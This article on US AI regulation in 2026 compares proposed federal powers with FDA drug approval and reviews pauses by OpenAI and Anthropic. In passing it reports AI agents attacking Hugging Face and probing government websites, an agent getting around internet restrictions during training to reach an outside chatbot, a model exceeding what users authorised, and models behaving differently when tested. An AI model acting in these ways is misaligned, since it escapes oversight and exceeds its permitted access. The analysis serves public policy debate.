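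Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill through the House without Republican votes, but they usually need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would require two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need the support of roughly 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January will lapse.

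There is more support for action on AI than for any particular power. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on the main ideas for a final bill. In the AP's September poll with NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That result might persuade some Republicans to vote for a power to halt dangerous models, but lawmakers would still have to decide who should hold it and what evidence should trigger it.

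### What drug approval takes for granted

People who want stronger rules often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new drug in the United States. A drug stays off the market until the company shows that it is safe and effective, so a finding of danger does not have to start a chain of reports and orders. This means patients wait while officials are unsure about a drug. Under the Frontier Act, by contrast, the Secretary has to justify any halt, so a company carries on while officials are unsure about its AI model.

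Approval works fairly well for drugs partly because scientists can measure the risk. Every tablet contains the same substance, the company names the illness the drug is meant to treat, and doctors can count how many patients get better or have a bad reaction. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular reaction, scientists can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That may be good enough for a drug that treats a serious illness.

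The same arithmetic is much less reassuring for AI. Suppose a model takes no dangerous action in 3,000 test runs, and a company then uses 30,000 copies that each complete ten tasks a day. The true failure rate could still be just under 1 in 1,000, which would mean almost 300 dangerous actions every day. Drug trial results also apply to later patients only if those patients resemble the people in the trial. Tests of a model have a similar limit, because a model that can tell when somebody is testing it may, unlike a drug, behave differently afterwards.

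AGI would be especially hard to approve because it would have no single intended use. The FDA can approve a drug for high blood pressure without establishing what it does for depression. But an official who approved a general model for programming would also be letting people ask it about chemistry, unless the developer could reliably restrict its use. The test result also wouldn't stay valid for long if the company updated the model every month.

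Drug regulators also rely on seeing what companies do. To test a drug, a company needs doctors, hospitals and volunteers, who can all notice when something goes wrong. An AI developer can train and use a model without involving anyone outside the company, so approval before sale would come after most of the dangers that METR and Apollo Research described.

An earlier stage of drug regulation is probably the better comparison. A company must apply to the FDA before it first gives an experimental drug to people. The agency has 30 days to object, and it can put a trial on hold at any time. Trials usually grow from a few dozen people to thousands. An AI regulator could similarly require a company to get permission before giving a new model to its own staff, and again before running thousands of copies or letting the model train a successor. If the regulator found a problem, relatively few people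 would depend on the model yet.

An approval system would bring AI closer to the conditions that make drug approval work, but officials would still lack some of the measurements they need. They can already test for some narrow dangers, such as a model's ability to break into a standard network, and could reasonably refuse permission on that basis. For loss of control or general ability, they would have to decide how much doubt to accept. If they demanded the certainty expected of a drug, they might never approve a frontier model, which would turn the approval system into a ban.

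Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act resembles FDA regulation more closely than the Frontier Act does. High-risk systems would undergo tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. AI companies would also need charters, renewed every ten years. The isolated facilities would help contain a model during testing, but its developer would already have trained it and might have been using it for months.

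OpenAI called for mandatory federal testing in June 2026, a month before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it asked for mandatory national rules more generally. When AI executives called for a slowdown that month, Trump was suspicious and asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". OpenAI's support for testing rules may be self-interested, since it already tests its models and a duty to test would add little to its work while binding competitors that do less. OpenAI and Anthropic also helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, so a Washington reporter quoted by Broadband Breakfast expects them to put up less resistance to similar federal rules.

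Whatever the motive behind it, mandatory testing would prevent companies from avoiding bad news by declining a test, and it would let officials compare developers. But a testing requirement only produces evidence. For it to stop a dangerous model, Congress would also have to decide what score counts as failing and what a company must do after it fails.

### When companies stopped by themselves

Until Congress decides what must happen after a test finds a dangerous model, American companies largely decide for themselves, as they did several times in 2026. Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

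Anthropic reasons that if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one may build the most powerful model, and the pause will have made the world less safe. But under a policy like this, two companies that are level would not have to pause, because neither has a significant lead. The promise would bind a company mostly when stopping put it at little disadvantage. A state law can also do little by enforcing a company's own framework, because the company can withdraw a commitment before keeping it becomes a serious disadvantage.

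The newsletter Transformer headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses", which turned out to be premature.

| Decision in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls | Until the work met them | Astra's release began on 3 September |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Training resumed |
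| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Other training continued |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | No end date | Some agent work was under way in October |
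| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for succeeding. This training can make a model much more capable, so these pauses affected development as well as release. They did not halt frontier AI development as a whole, because Anthropic kept finishing new models and OpenAI gave other models most of the computation it took from Astra.

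OpenAI's Astra is the best example of how a company responds when a test finds a dangerous ability. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework called for a halt to further development at that level until OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI restricted some of the work, strengthened its controls and confirmed the critical rating on 1 September. It began to release the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

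Whether this counts as success depends on the aim. It was fairly impressive as a way to reduce misuse, because the finding reached people with authority over the model, they had a policy to follow, and customers got a safer version than they otherwise would have. But OpenAI not only found the danger but also wrote the standard, decided when it had met the standard, and earned money from the release. The most dangerous version still existed inside the company, so applying the same process to AGI would at best have kept part of it from the public.

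The September pause went further because it covered training, testing and use. According to the Press Trust of India, it followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

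OpenAI gave no date for ending the pause and named no outsider who would have to agree to end it. Its figures show agents completing research tasks in October, so either some of the paused work had resumed or less capable models were doing the tasks. Epoch later tested a model called GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause did not end the Astra line.

GPT-6.1 Astra was the only one of these models whose release OpenAI shelved outright. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and would have lost revenue by holding it back, so this is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a release without any law. Keeping the base model also made sense for the company, because a base model has most of the knowledge that the finished product uses, and the bad behaviour may have come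 from later training that OpenAI could do differently.

For somebody trying to prevent AGI, however, the base model matters most, because the company can use it to build something more capable. An emergency order under the Frontier Act would by default cover the model it named and any model made by modifying that model's weights. If the order named only GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could argue that it was free to return to the earlier base model and train it again. To prevent that, the Secretary would have to know that the base model existed and name it too.
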